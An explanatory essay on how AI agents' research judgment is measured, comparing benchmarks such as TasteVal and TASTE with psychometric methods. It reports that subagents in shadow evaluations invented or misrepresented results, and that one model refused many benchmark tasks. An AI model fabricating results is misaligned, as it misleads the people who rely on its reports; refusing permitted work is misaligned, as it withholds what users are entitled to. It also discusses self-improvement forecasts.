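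The published figures fit this explanation. The compute multiplier rose sevenfold between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the performance multiplier nearly doubled. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold, but the performance multiplier rose only 13%.

The rule for the weaker run can also magnify small differences. Suppose a model and an expert both reach 1.00 after 20 hours, and only one of them later improves, to 1.01. The model's compute multiplier is 2 if the model improves and 0.5 if the expert does. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of such jumps, but they are most likely when models are close to the expert level, as they have been recently, so they may account for some of the acceleration.

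The two scores also rank the 20 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). This is weaker evidence for a single trait than it looks, because both scores come from the same runs, so a lucky run raises both.

Alternatively, the compute multiplier may mostly measure how fast a model reaches a good standard solution, while the performance multiplier also depends on finding something better. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that the best possible scores are far above the experts', so a score ceiling doesn't explain why the leading models' performance multipliers are all close to 1.1. The models may have run out of ideas. Claude Fable 5.0 classified 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty and found none with a major component new to the literature. But it found none among the experts' submissions either, so a lack of invention doesn't distinguish the models from the experts.

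Newer models also keep improving their results for longer. After 30 GPU hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Speed and persistence seem to have improved together, so the simpler explanation is that the compute and performance multipliers measure the same trait on different scales. An evaluator could test this by calculating the compute multiplier from half of each model's runs and the performance multiplier from the other half. Models that were consistently fast but finished with mediocre scores would be evidence of two traits.

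A third measure has improved more steadily. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, given the results that preceded each one. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing time to get it. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Different units could again explain the difference in pace, so comparing growth rates is a poor way to tell how many separate traits the measures reflect.

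### Good results without careful habits

The experts and the best models worked in noticeably different ways. The table shows how many experiments they proposed and how many they canceled partway through.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Proposed per run | Canceled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
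| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Best expert attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 23.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 44.0 | 0.3 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 22.5 | 0.2 |

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than experts at deciding whether a result is significant. Yet Fable's final scores were about as good as the experts'.

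One possible reason is that repeating runs helped little on these tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn designed to have little scoring noise. If a change improves a score by three times the standard deviation between identical runs, running each version once will identify the better one about 98% of the time. If the improvement is only half a standard deviation, one run of each will identify it about 64% of the time, and four runs of each only 76%. An agent that never repeats a run therefore saves computing time, but it makes many mistakes when the scoring is noisy.

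But an agent can't know which kind of task it has until it measures the noise at least once, so the experts' habit was good judgment even if it didn't improve their scores here. A benchmark of quiet tasks won't reward this habit, and a laboratory that relied on the score could be disappointed by the same agent's work on a noisy problem.

The counts in the table are also hard to interpret. Fable put several training runs into one experiment, while experts usually changed one thing at a time. An agent has less reason to cancel an experiment halfway if other parts of it may still be useful, so Fable's few cancellations aren't evidence that it was stubborn. The experts' total also includes 5.6 proposals per run that never started because the checking model rejected them, mostly for missing details.

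Across the 20 models, the number of canceled experiments has a rank correlation of 0.72 with the compute multiplier. This is weak evidence that canceling experiments shows good judgment, because newer models tend to have both more cancellations and higher multipliers. Among the 11 leading models released since December 2025, the correlation is only 0.33, which could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra almost never canceled an experiment, and its compute multiplier was among the highest.

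An agent's conduct can also change while its result stays almost the same. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone instead of leaving the coding to a separate agent. It ran about three times as many training runs, checked its score about half as often and was slightly more likely to act on noise. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when a separate agent did the coding.

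In another variant, Claude Opus 5.0 could not wait idly for an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens of thinking and output. It then often predicted results, wrote down conditions for stopping an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. Even if the gain is real, the more careful habits may not have caused it, because the extra thinking may also have led directly to better experiments.

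Jaffe and Sherburn measured how far each model's chosen final submission fell short of the best one it had produced, a form of regret. Regret was low for both the strongest and weakest models and higher for those in between. Low regret may reflect good choices by a strong model, but a weak model may have low regret only because its submissions were similar in quality.

### When the agent has to define progress

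Most research doesn't come with a reliable score, so Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models on versions of four tasks with the scoring rule withheld. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, but with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had the scoring rule, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with experts who also lacked it.

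Both models built their own test data in almost every run. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden data to be. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. Claude Opus 5.0 therefore had both the better method and the better result, but its test data can't explain much of its lead. It was already eight times as efficient as Claude Opus 4.5 when both models could see the scoring rule, and about nine times as efficient when neither could.

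### Two projects that went badly

In the shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and were left to decide much more for themselves. David Africa gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 (reject), and Viet Nguyen gave the paper on tabular data 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The same model had roughly matched the best experts' final scores on *TasteVal*. One likely reason for the difference is that *TasteVal* gave models the question and, in its main version, a score to improve, and didn't let them stop before the budget ran out. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to recognize for themselves that their work wasn't good enough, and both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. An evaluator who used only *TasteVal* would miss this weakness.

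The standards also differed. *TasteVal* compares models with people who had the same budget, while Africa and Nguyen judged the agents' papers by the standards of a leading conference. The original authors spent months on their own papers. Kirgis and colleagues didn't give human researchers the same questions and six days, so the grades don't show whether people would have shown better judgment under those conditions.

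The agents whose conduct was criticized also produced poor results. The Personas agent stopped exploring after five of the 42 hours it had planned. The agent on the tabular-data project was designing a detector to warn when a model had become less accurate on new data. It considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.

The agents did other things well, such as reporting negative results honestly and making their results reproducible. The main agents caught five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented results, and corrected them before the final drafts. When a new experiment seemed to reverse the main finding of the tabular-data project, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Nguyen called the paper's honesty "commendable" in a review that gave the paper the lowest possible grade. Both failed projects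 would have scored highly on a process metric based on honesty or error-checking.

Two projects are too few to show that poor conduct predicts poor results, especially since both received low grades. Evaluators would need successful projects too, to see whether the agents behaved differently in them. Someone who doesn't know the grades should code the logs, because a reader who knows that a project failed may be quicker to call a decision premature, as Baron and Hershey's students judged decisions more harshly after bad outcomes.

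The rerun of the tabular-data project makes the share of budget used look like an especially unreliable measure of how well an agent manages its budget. The agent in the earlier run spent too little. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its budget in about two days and spent most of it trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing a candidate solution at a larger scale or writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues again found no new contribution, and AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts.

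### When is dropping an idea good judgment?

Both main agents dropped their first ideas early, but the decisions may not have been equally bad. If Africa was right about the small training sets, the Personas agent's tests were weak evidence against its hypothesis. Nguyen wrote that in his experience the signals the other agent had tried "don't work", so that agent was probably right to drop them. But it wrongly concluded from their failure that every other signal would fail too.

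The tabular-data agent would score high on a metric that rewards dropping failing approaches quickly and low on one that penalizes early abandonment, but neither metric would identify its actual mistake.

The strength of the test is one thing such metrics leave out. Suppose that an agent gives an idea a 50% chance of being right, and that a test wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The test's *power* is the chance that it detects a real effect. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right becomes:

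chance after a null result = (1 − power) / (1 − power + 0.95)

If an idea starts with a 50% chance of being right, a null result at the 5% significance level lowers that chance by an amount that depends on the test's power. With 90% power, the chance falls to about 10%, and dropping the idea is usually sensible. With 20% power, it falls only to 46%, so the agent has learned very little. In both cases, the log would show an agent dropping an idea after one null result.

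Even an idea with a 46% chance may be worth dropping if the agent has a better one and only a few hours left. With 100 hours left and no better idea, running a stronger test is usually better. A reviewer judging the decision therefore needs to know how strong the test was, what the alternatives were and how much of the budget remained.

Persistence is just as ambiguous. The Personas agent spent much of its computing time confirming its negative finding on more models, which could be thoroughness or a way of avoiding harder questions. It later compared its method with a rival method on the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The experiment was a good one to run, although it weakened the paper.

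Evaluators could test such decisions by copying the whole project when an agent decides to drop an idea, which isn't possible with human researchers. One copy would carry on as planned, and the other would first run a stronger test of the idea. Over many decisions, evaluators would learn how often agents drop ideas that deserved more work and how much computing the extra tests waste. *TasteVal* would be an easy place to start, because evaluators could let some canceled experiments run to the end.

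### From a benchmark score to a takeoff forecast

In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his expected date for AI that can fully improve itself from 2028 to 2027. His reasons included the *TasteVal* benchmark and recent results in mathematics, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026).

Jaffe and Sherburn worked out what their trend would imply for the AI Futures Model, which simulates how quickly AI could speed up its own development. One of the model's inputs is how much research taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. In *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

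Replacing 8 with 4.6 raised the share of simulations with a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In this scenario, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. It also moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Kokotajlo and two of the model's other creators supported the design of *TasteVal*, so the benchmark isn't fully independent of the forecast.

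The change from 51% to 88% makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Its 95% confidence interval, 3.1 to 8.8 points, includes Kokotajlo's original figure, so the data don't rule out leaving the forecast unchanged.

Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar calculation with an economic model of self-improving AI. They found that progress could sustain itself under most of the model's estimates if AI directed all experiments and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic estimates, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending.

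Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, and list the assumptions behind them. The recent trend, which covers less than a year, has to continue. The compute multiplier also has to grow as fast in real AI development as it does on *TasteVal*, where each experiment uses one GPU and results are quick to check. The tests without a scoring rule slightly support the assumption about the multiplier, since both models lost a similar share of their efficiency. But those tests covered only two models and four tasks, each still on one GPU.

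The assumption with the least evidence is that the parts of research taste *TasteVal* leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts it measures. In *AI #189*, the blogger thezvi wrote that AIs are good at "the type of research taste we can measure". Suppose that overall taste depends equally on running experiments and choosing problems, so that doubling only one of them raises it by about 41%. If experimental taste doubled every 4.6 points and the choice of problems didn't improve, overall taste would double every 9.2 points, slower than Kokotajlo had assumed before *TasteVal*.

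## Do the measures rank the same agents alike?

If tests of research judgment all measure one trait, an agent that does well on one test should usually do well on the others, even though the tasks differ. This is hard to check with published scores because researchers tend to test whichever models are newest when they start. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on *TASTE*, and Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 on *TasteVal*, but the two studies had only seven models in common.

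### The models that the studies share

The table below is this reference's own comparison of published scores. It includes every model that appeared in at least two of *TASTE*, *TasteVal*, *rTaste*, and Trehan and Chopra's test of future directions. The *rTaste* columns give the share of a model's proposed experiments that met each of the study's two standards. All models ran at their maximum reasoning setting unless otherwise noted in the table.

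| | *TASTE* accuracy | *TasteVal* compute multiplier | *rTaste*: sound, valuable and new | *rTaste*: beyond the paper, not obvious | Took the future-directions test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 2.30 | 65% | 15% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.72 | 53% | 10% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 1.60 | 59% | 60% | |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 51% | 1.29 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 0.84 | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 0.59 | | | |
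| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 0.50 | | | |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 0.45 (reasoning on) | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 0.40 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% (10,000 thinking tokens) | 0.12 (24,000 thinking tokens) | | | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% (10,000 thinking tokens) | | | | yes |

A model's settings can change its place in the ranking. Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Settings can also vary within a single column. In *rTaste*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 30 of its 65 experiments at medium effort because its replies at maximum effort had exceeded the length limit.

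The future-directions test shares two models with *TASTE* and one with *TasteVal*. Two unrelated rankings of two models would match half the time by chance. *TasteVal* and *rTaste* share three models, but unrelated rankings of three would still match exactly one time in six. Only *TASTE* and *TasteVal* share enough models to make a correlation worth calculating.

### Three answers from the same seven models

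A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two measures and ignores the size of the gaps between them:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kimi K3, for example, came first of the seven on *TASTE* and fifth on *TasteVal*, so its d² is 16. The seven d² values add up to 52, which gives a correlation of 0.07. On this evidence, a model's rank on one test is almost unrelated to its rank on the other.

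Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have matching settings in the two studies. The correlation among the other five models is 0.80.

The wording of the task also makes a large difference. The main *TASTE* scores come from asking models to predict how a particular researcher rated the proposals. Baig and colleagues also asked the models for their own opinions and checked these against the same labels. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 62% when asked for its own opinion, up from 51%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46%, down from 54%. With the own-opinion scores, the correlation across all seven models is 0.59.

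Three reasonable choices give correlations of 0.07, 0.80 and 0.59, none clearly different from zero. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly or be exactly reversed 1.7% of the time. The next-strongest correlation is 0.90, with one pair of neighbors swapped, and a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, occurs by chance 8.3% of the time. With five models, then, only a perfect match or reversal reaches the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, and 0.80 falls well short. With seven models, a correlation of about 0.79 would reach it.

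Claude Fable 5 had the best score on *TASTE*, but Jaffe and Sherburn left it out because it refused many of their tasks, and tested Claude Fable 5.1 instead. Treating the two as one model would raise the correlation from 0.07 to 0.38, but it would also assume that a new version has the same judgment as the old one, which is part of what such a comparison is meant to test.

### Near chance on one test, above the experts on another

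The most striking case in the table is Claude Opus 5.0, which was more efficient than the best human attempts on *TasteVal* but predicted researchers' preferences on *TASTE* no better than chance. The simplest explanation is that its *TASTE* score, based on only 92 pairs, is unreliable.

Unreliability affects the whole *TASTE* ranking. The 19 models' scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and independent guessing by every model would produce about 5.2. The comparison is rough because the models all judged the same pairs and may have made similar mistakes, but it gives little reason to think that the differences between models would recur with a new set of proposals. Some of the variation also comes from the order in which the proposals are presented. Swapping two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average, and models that changed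 more tended to score lower (a correlation of -0.46).

This much noise could hide a strong relationship. Suppose the true correlation between the two traits is 0.80, and the reliabilities are 0.20 for *TASTE* and 0.90 for *TasteVal*. The observed correlation would then average about 0.34, and researchers would need about 66 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The two tests also use different criteria, and there is direct evidence that this matters. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was easier to complete and which was newer. Claude Opus 5.0's importance ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with its own preferences but only 0.07 with the researchers' choices. Its novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with the researchers' choices and -0.22 with its own preferences. It could to some extent tell which idea was newer,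 and the researchers tended to prefer newer ideas, but it slightly preferred less novel ones. The other four models' novelty ratings also correlated with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51), but hardly with the models' own preferences.

Such a model could raise its *TASTE* score by giving novelty more weight, without getting better at telling good research from bad. *TasteVal* doesn't reward novelty for its own sake. In 92% of the human experts' final submissions, the experts had only tuned or combined components that were essentially as published.

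Another possible explanation is that the tests measure different traits. Judging someone else's short proposal may not require the same skill as planning a series of experiments and learning from each result. But noise and different criteria could produce the whole discrepancy. To separate the explanations, evaluators could ask researchers which they prefer among experiments that *TasteVal* agents had already run, then test whether the models that best predict these preferences also best predict the results.

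A comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.0 points more toward noise. Their compute multipliers differ more than tenfold, and the confidence intervals don't overlap (0.05 to 0.24 and 0.69 to 2.33). Yet the older model scored three points higher on *TASTE*, while the newer one led by 16 points when both gave their own opinion. Nobody predicted this result, so the test would need to be repeated with more proposals before it could count as a finding.

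### Two counts of the same experiments

In *rTaste*, the two columns of the table come from the same experiments, so differences in tasks or settings can't explain why they disagree. Across Kanke's six models, the two counts have a rank correlation of 0.32, below the threshold of about 0.89 needed for significance with a sample that small.

Unreliability doesn't explain the largest disagreement. On all seven source papers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed more experiments that were original in this sense than Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 did, by an average of 48 percentage points (95% confidence interval 29 to 66).

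A difference in criteria explains much more. The first count includes experiments that are sound, valuable and new, where "new" means only that nobody has published a similar one. The source papers were a few weeks old, so most of the obvious follow-ups were new in this sense. The second count excludes any experiment that only checks one of the source paper's claims, however useful the check. About half of Claude Opus 5.5's experiments (33 of 65) were such checks, compared with 8 of 69 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

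Originality could still be a separate trait, or the Claude models may have a habit of testing claims before building on them. Telling every model to go beyond the paper would help distinguish the two. If the Claude models caught up, the gap would reflect that habit.

Each model worked both alone and as a team, so the published figures are also enough to build a small multitrait-multimethod matrix. The rank correlations in it are again this reference's own calculations.

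| | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| First count, alone and as a team | 0.83 |
| Second count, alone and as a team | 0.58 |
| Both counts, alone | -0.09 |
| Both counts, as a team | 0.81 |

If the counts measured two distinct traits, the top two values should be clearly higher than the bottom two. They are for models working alone, but not for teams. Much of the difference comes from Claude Opus 5.5, which proposed two experiments that met the second standard when it worked alone and eight when it worked as a team. With only six models, we can't tell whether teamwork caused this difference or it happened by chance.

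### Could it all be general ability?

Even if the measures agreed, general ability could be the reason, and it is a serious alternative explanation for the *TasteVal* results. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier, on a logarithmic scale, against the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted one line to the models before GPT-5.2 and another from GPT-5.2 onward. The two lines account for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95).

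That figure slightly overstates the relationship, because two lines with a freely chosen break can fit 17 models more closely than one line can. A single line has an R² of 0.85, or a correlation of about 0.92. Release date does about as well as the index, with an R² of 0.96 for two lines and 0.82 for one. Anything that has improved steadily since 2023 would probably show a similar pattern.

In *TASTE*, by contrast, the rank correlation between accuracy and release date across 19 models is zero to two decimal places. A low correlation with general ability is evidence that a test measures something distinct (discriminant validity) only if the test is reliable, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

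#### What remains after removing general ability

Researchers often deal with a rival explanation by calculating a *partial correlation*, which estimates how strongly two measures would be related among cases with the same value of a third. For measures A and B and general ability G:

partial r = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))

Suppose two measures of research judgment correlate at 0.80 with each other, and each correlates at 0.90 with general ability. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, between them. The partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. The correlation of 0.80 is therefore no evidence that the measures share anything beyond general ability.

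The result is very sensitive to small errors. If the two measures correlated at 0.85 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.21, and at 0.75 it would be -0.32. No study of research judgment has tested enough models to tell these values apart.

Partial correlations can also suggest a shared trait beyond general ability where none exists, if the measure of general ability is noisy. For example, suppose two tests measure only general ability, each with its own random error. If each test correlates 0.90 with true general ability, they correlate 0.81 with each other. Controlling for an index of general ability with a reliability of 0.80 leaves a partial correlation of 0.46. This correlation comes entirely from the part of general ability that the index missed, but it could be mistaken for evidence of research judgment.

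#### A trait can grow with general ability and still be distinct

Research judgment could be correlated with general ability and still be a separate skill. Reading and arithmetic are related in this way. In a school with pupils from six to twelve, scores on the two subjects will be strongly correlated because both improve with age. But a teacher can improve one without the other, and some children are good at only one.

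General ability may also be one cause of good judgment, since an agent that reasons well should find it easier to interpret an experiment. If so, controlling for general ability removes part of the trait that evaluators want to measure. A partial correlation near zero would show that the scores provide little information about an agent beyond its general ability, but it would not show that research judgment doesn't exist.

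A laboratory that already knows an agent's score on the Epoch index benefits from paying for a *TasteVal* score only if the second score improves its predictions. The best check would be to find models with similar index scores but different compute multipliers and compare their work on new projects. If the models with higher multipliers did better, the multiplier would contain useful information that the index lacks.

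The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 points on the index before the break at GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterward. This could mean that developers began to improve research judgment separately from other abilities. But the way a compute multiplier is calculated can also make it rise faster near the experts' level, so the same break could appear even if general ability were the only trait involved.

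### Why language models make a poor sample

The statistics used to validate tests come from studies of people, where a psychologist can recruit several hundred largely unrelated participants. Five of the seven models in both *TASTE* and *TasteVal* are successive versions of Claude Opus, so they are more like repeated measurements of one participant than five separate participants. Almost any two skills that improved over those versions would rank them in a similar order.

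Models from the same company also tend to make the same choices. Trehan and Chopra measured how often the two models in each of the 28 pairs among their eight models had the same outcome, such as preferring the authors' direction in both orders. Pairs matched 61.9% of the time on average, and all three same-company pairs were above that average. The two OpenAI models both rejected the authors' direction in both orders on 26.2% of the questions, compared with an average of 15.6% across all pairs.

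Such similarities reduce the information in a sample. If the scores of five related models correlate at 0.70 with one another, their average is only about as precise as an average of 1.3 independent models. Correlations between tests lose precision for the same reason. Even models from different companies aren't fully independent, because they learn from much of the same public text.

Including models from many developers and treating each developer's models as a group in the analysis would help more than testing each model with several kinds of software or reasoning settings. Those extra tests would add rows to the table, but the rows would be related too.

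### Separating capabilities from size

Kearns tried to solve a similar problem for ordinary benchmarks. Psychologists use *latent factor models*, which explain many test scores by a few unobserved abilities plus measurement error. When researchers apply this method to AI benchmarks, they tend to find one dominant factor, which mostly reflects each model's parameter count. The standard method doesn't account for parameter count because people have no equivalent.

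Computer scientists have an alternative called observational scaling laws, which compresses benchmark scores into a few summary numbers and uses these to predict performance on other tasks. But this method ignores measurement error, so the summary numbers partly reflect quirks of the particular benchmarks, and the main one is again a proxy for model size.

Kearns combined the two approaches in a *structured capabilities model*. In simplified form, it has two steps:

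capability = a + b × log(size) + the model's own variation

score = c × capability + measurement error

Kearns fitted a statistical model in which a language model's size can affect its scores only through its capabilities, and each language model may be better or worse than its size would predict. The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The statistical model fitted better than the ordinary latent factor model, after allowing for complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

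If expert ratings, forced choices and project results still agreed after controlling for model size, general progress would be a less convincing explanation for their agreement. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of the models that dominate the table above. Controlling for size also wouldn't account for other differences that matter for agents, such as effort settings. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier more than doubled between low and maximum effort, with no change in size.

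### A test of 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the ideas behind the multitrait-multimethod matrix on a much larger scale. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 were meant to measure four kinds of capability, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were meant to measure seven aspects of safety, such as bias. They labeled each benchmark with the concept its designers said it measured and calculated the rank correlation between every pair.

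If the labels are accurate, benchmarks for the same concept should rank models more alike than benchmarks for different concepts. Desai and colleagues accounted for related models by repeatedly drawing whole model families at random, instead of single models, to estimate the uncertainty in their results.

They also looked at individual questions, using a model from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty:

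chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

For each pair of benchmarks whose answers were scored only as right or wrong, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability for each AI model across both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and checked which version predicted the hidden answers better. If separate abilities predict no better than a shared one, the answers are no evidence that the two benchmarks measure different things.

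Rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability, so the benchmarks largely failed to distinguish between capabilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

BBQ, a test of social bias, seemed to be mislabeled, because its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that it may measure reasoning, and note that it is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model.

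These results depend partly on how the researchers grouped the benchmarks. Two tests labeled "reasoning" may rank agents differently because one is a poor test, or because their designers had different but equally sensible ideas of reasoning. The study also left out multi-turn tasks and tasks that need human graders, so none of its tasks resembled a research project.

Even so, research judgment is probably at least as hard to separate from general ability as knowledge is from reasoning, and its evaluators have far fewer models to work with. The effect of answer format is also a reason to be cautious about forced-choice tests. In both *TASTE* and the future-directions test, a model picks one of two short descriptions of research. If a larger set of models ranked alike on both, the shared format could be the reason. Agreement between either of them and *TasteVal*, where agents plan experiments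 and learn from the results, would be more convincing.

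## Is research judgment one capability or several?

Even with better data than *TASTE* and *TasteVal* provide, an evaluator would need to know what pattern of scores to expect. There are four plausible accounts of how the abilities behind research judgment fit together:

- **One trait.** An agent with more research judgment chooses better problems, designs better experiments, interprets results more accurately and stops at better times, whatever the topic.
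- **A common core with task-specific parts.** Good researchers share something general, such as a habit of asking how they might be wrong, but their success on a project also depends on knowledge and experience specific to it.
- **Separate abilities.** Choosing, designing, interpreting and stopping are different skills. Each carries over from one topic to another, but an agent can be good at one and bad at the rest.
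- **A label for a bundle.** People use "research judgment" for many unrelated things, such as knowing which training methods work or being cautious about noise, and these have no common cause.

The accounts predict different correlations and different effects of training:

| | Same skill, different topics | Different skills, same topic | Training an agent in one skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | strong correlation | strong correlation | improves every skill |
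| Common core | moderate correlation | moderate correlation | improves the other skills a little |
| Separate abilities | strong correlation | weak correlation | improves that skill on every topic |
| Label for a bundle | weak correlation | weak correlation | improves only very similar tasks |

These predictions are for what remains after an evaluator has accounted for general ability.

### Traits that cause scores, and scores that make up an index

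If research judgment is one trait, it should cause the scores. Psychologists call this a *reflective model*. Schauber, Hecht and Nouns, in *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation*, give the example of a student who repeatedly cheats in exams and seems to have plagiarized his homework. People conclude that he is dishonest, treat his dishonesty as the cause of both, and expect him to cheat again. For each score:

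score = strength of the link × trait + error

Because all the scores have the same cause, they should correlate, and an evaluator could drop one without changing what the total measures.

In a *formative model*, the scores make up the index instead:

index = w₁ × choosing + w₂ × designing + w₃ × interpreting + w₄ × stopping

Socioeconomic status is a common example. Researchers calculate it from income, education and occupation. If someone takes a pay cut, their status falls because their income fell, not the other way round. Weak correlations between the parts of such an index aren't a fault. But dropping one part changes what the index means, and somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose one agent scores 80 for choosing and 40 for interpreting, and another scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, they tie at 60. If choosing counts for 70% of the index, the first agent leads by 68 to 56.

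An evaluator can still compute an overall score if the abilities are separate or "research judgment" is only a label. The score would then describe a mixture the evaluator chose, much as a decathlon total does.

### Splitting the variation in scores

To find out how much performance carries over between tasks, an evaluator can give several agents the same tasks and divide the variation in their scores into parts. Psychologists call this approach generalizability theory. *Agent variance* is how much the agents differ in their average over all the tasks they might have received. *Agent-by-task variance* is how much an agent's lead or deficit changes from one task to another. Some tasks are also harder for everyone, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The reliability of an agent's average score is then:

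reliability = agent variance / (agent variance + agent-by-task variance / number of tasks)

Suppose the agent variance is 0.2 and the agent-by-task variance is 0.6. With one task, reliability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. With eight tasks, as in *TasteVal*, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6/8), or about 0.73.

If each agent attempts each task only once, the agent-by-task variance includes luck. Repeated runs can separate luck from real differences in which tasks suit which agents, but they are a poor substitute for more tasks. Suppose luck accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6 and these differences account for the other 0.4. Running one task eight times would raise the reliability only from 0.25 to 0.32, because it would average out luck but not the agent's fit with that task.

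A reliable average doesn't prove that there is a single trait. For example, choosing and interpreting could be unrelated abilities, each with a variance of 0.4. If four tasks depend only on choosing, four depend only on interpreting, and each task has its own error with a variance of 0.4, the average over all eight tasks has a reliability of 0.80. A second test built the same way would then rank agents very similarly.

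An evaluator could test whether choosing and interpreting are separate capabilities by splitting the tasks into halves in two ways and comparing the correlations. If the capabilities were unrelated, scores on halves with two tasks of each kind could still correlate at 0.67. If one half had all the choosing tasks and the other all the interpreting tasks, the correlation would be zero.

### Doctors who do well on one case and badly on the next

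Medical educators once hoped to find a general skill of clinical problem-solving that they could teach. The best-known attempt is *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978). In studies of this kind, physicians and students interviewed people playing patients and thought aloud as they worked. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts that both groups used much the same method, forming a few hypotheses early and then looking for information to test them. Experts differed mainly in having better hypotheses, and good performance on one case didn't predict good performance on another.

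Medical educators use the term *case specificity* to mean that how well someone does on one case only weakly predicts how well they do on another. *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, a report on a teaching trial, puts the typical correlation between performance on two cases at 0.1 to 0.3. By 1985, the educator Christine McGuire was calling the search for a general skill the pursuit of a "chimera", according to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*.

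Low correlations between single cases are evidence against a trait that dominates every performance, but they are compatible with a weaker ability common to all cases. If scores on any two cases correlate at 0.2, the average score over eight cases has a reliability of about 0.67. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, also suggest that the low correlations may be partly an artifact of imprecise measurement.

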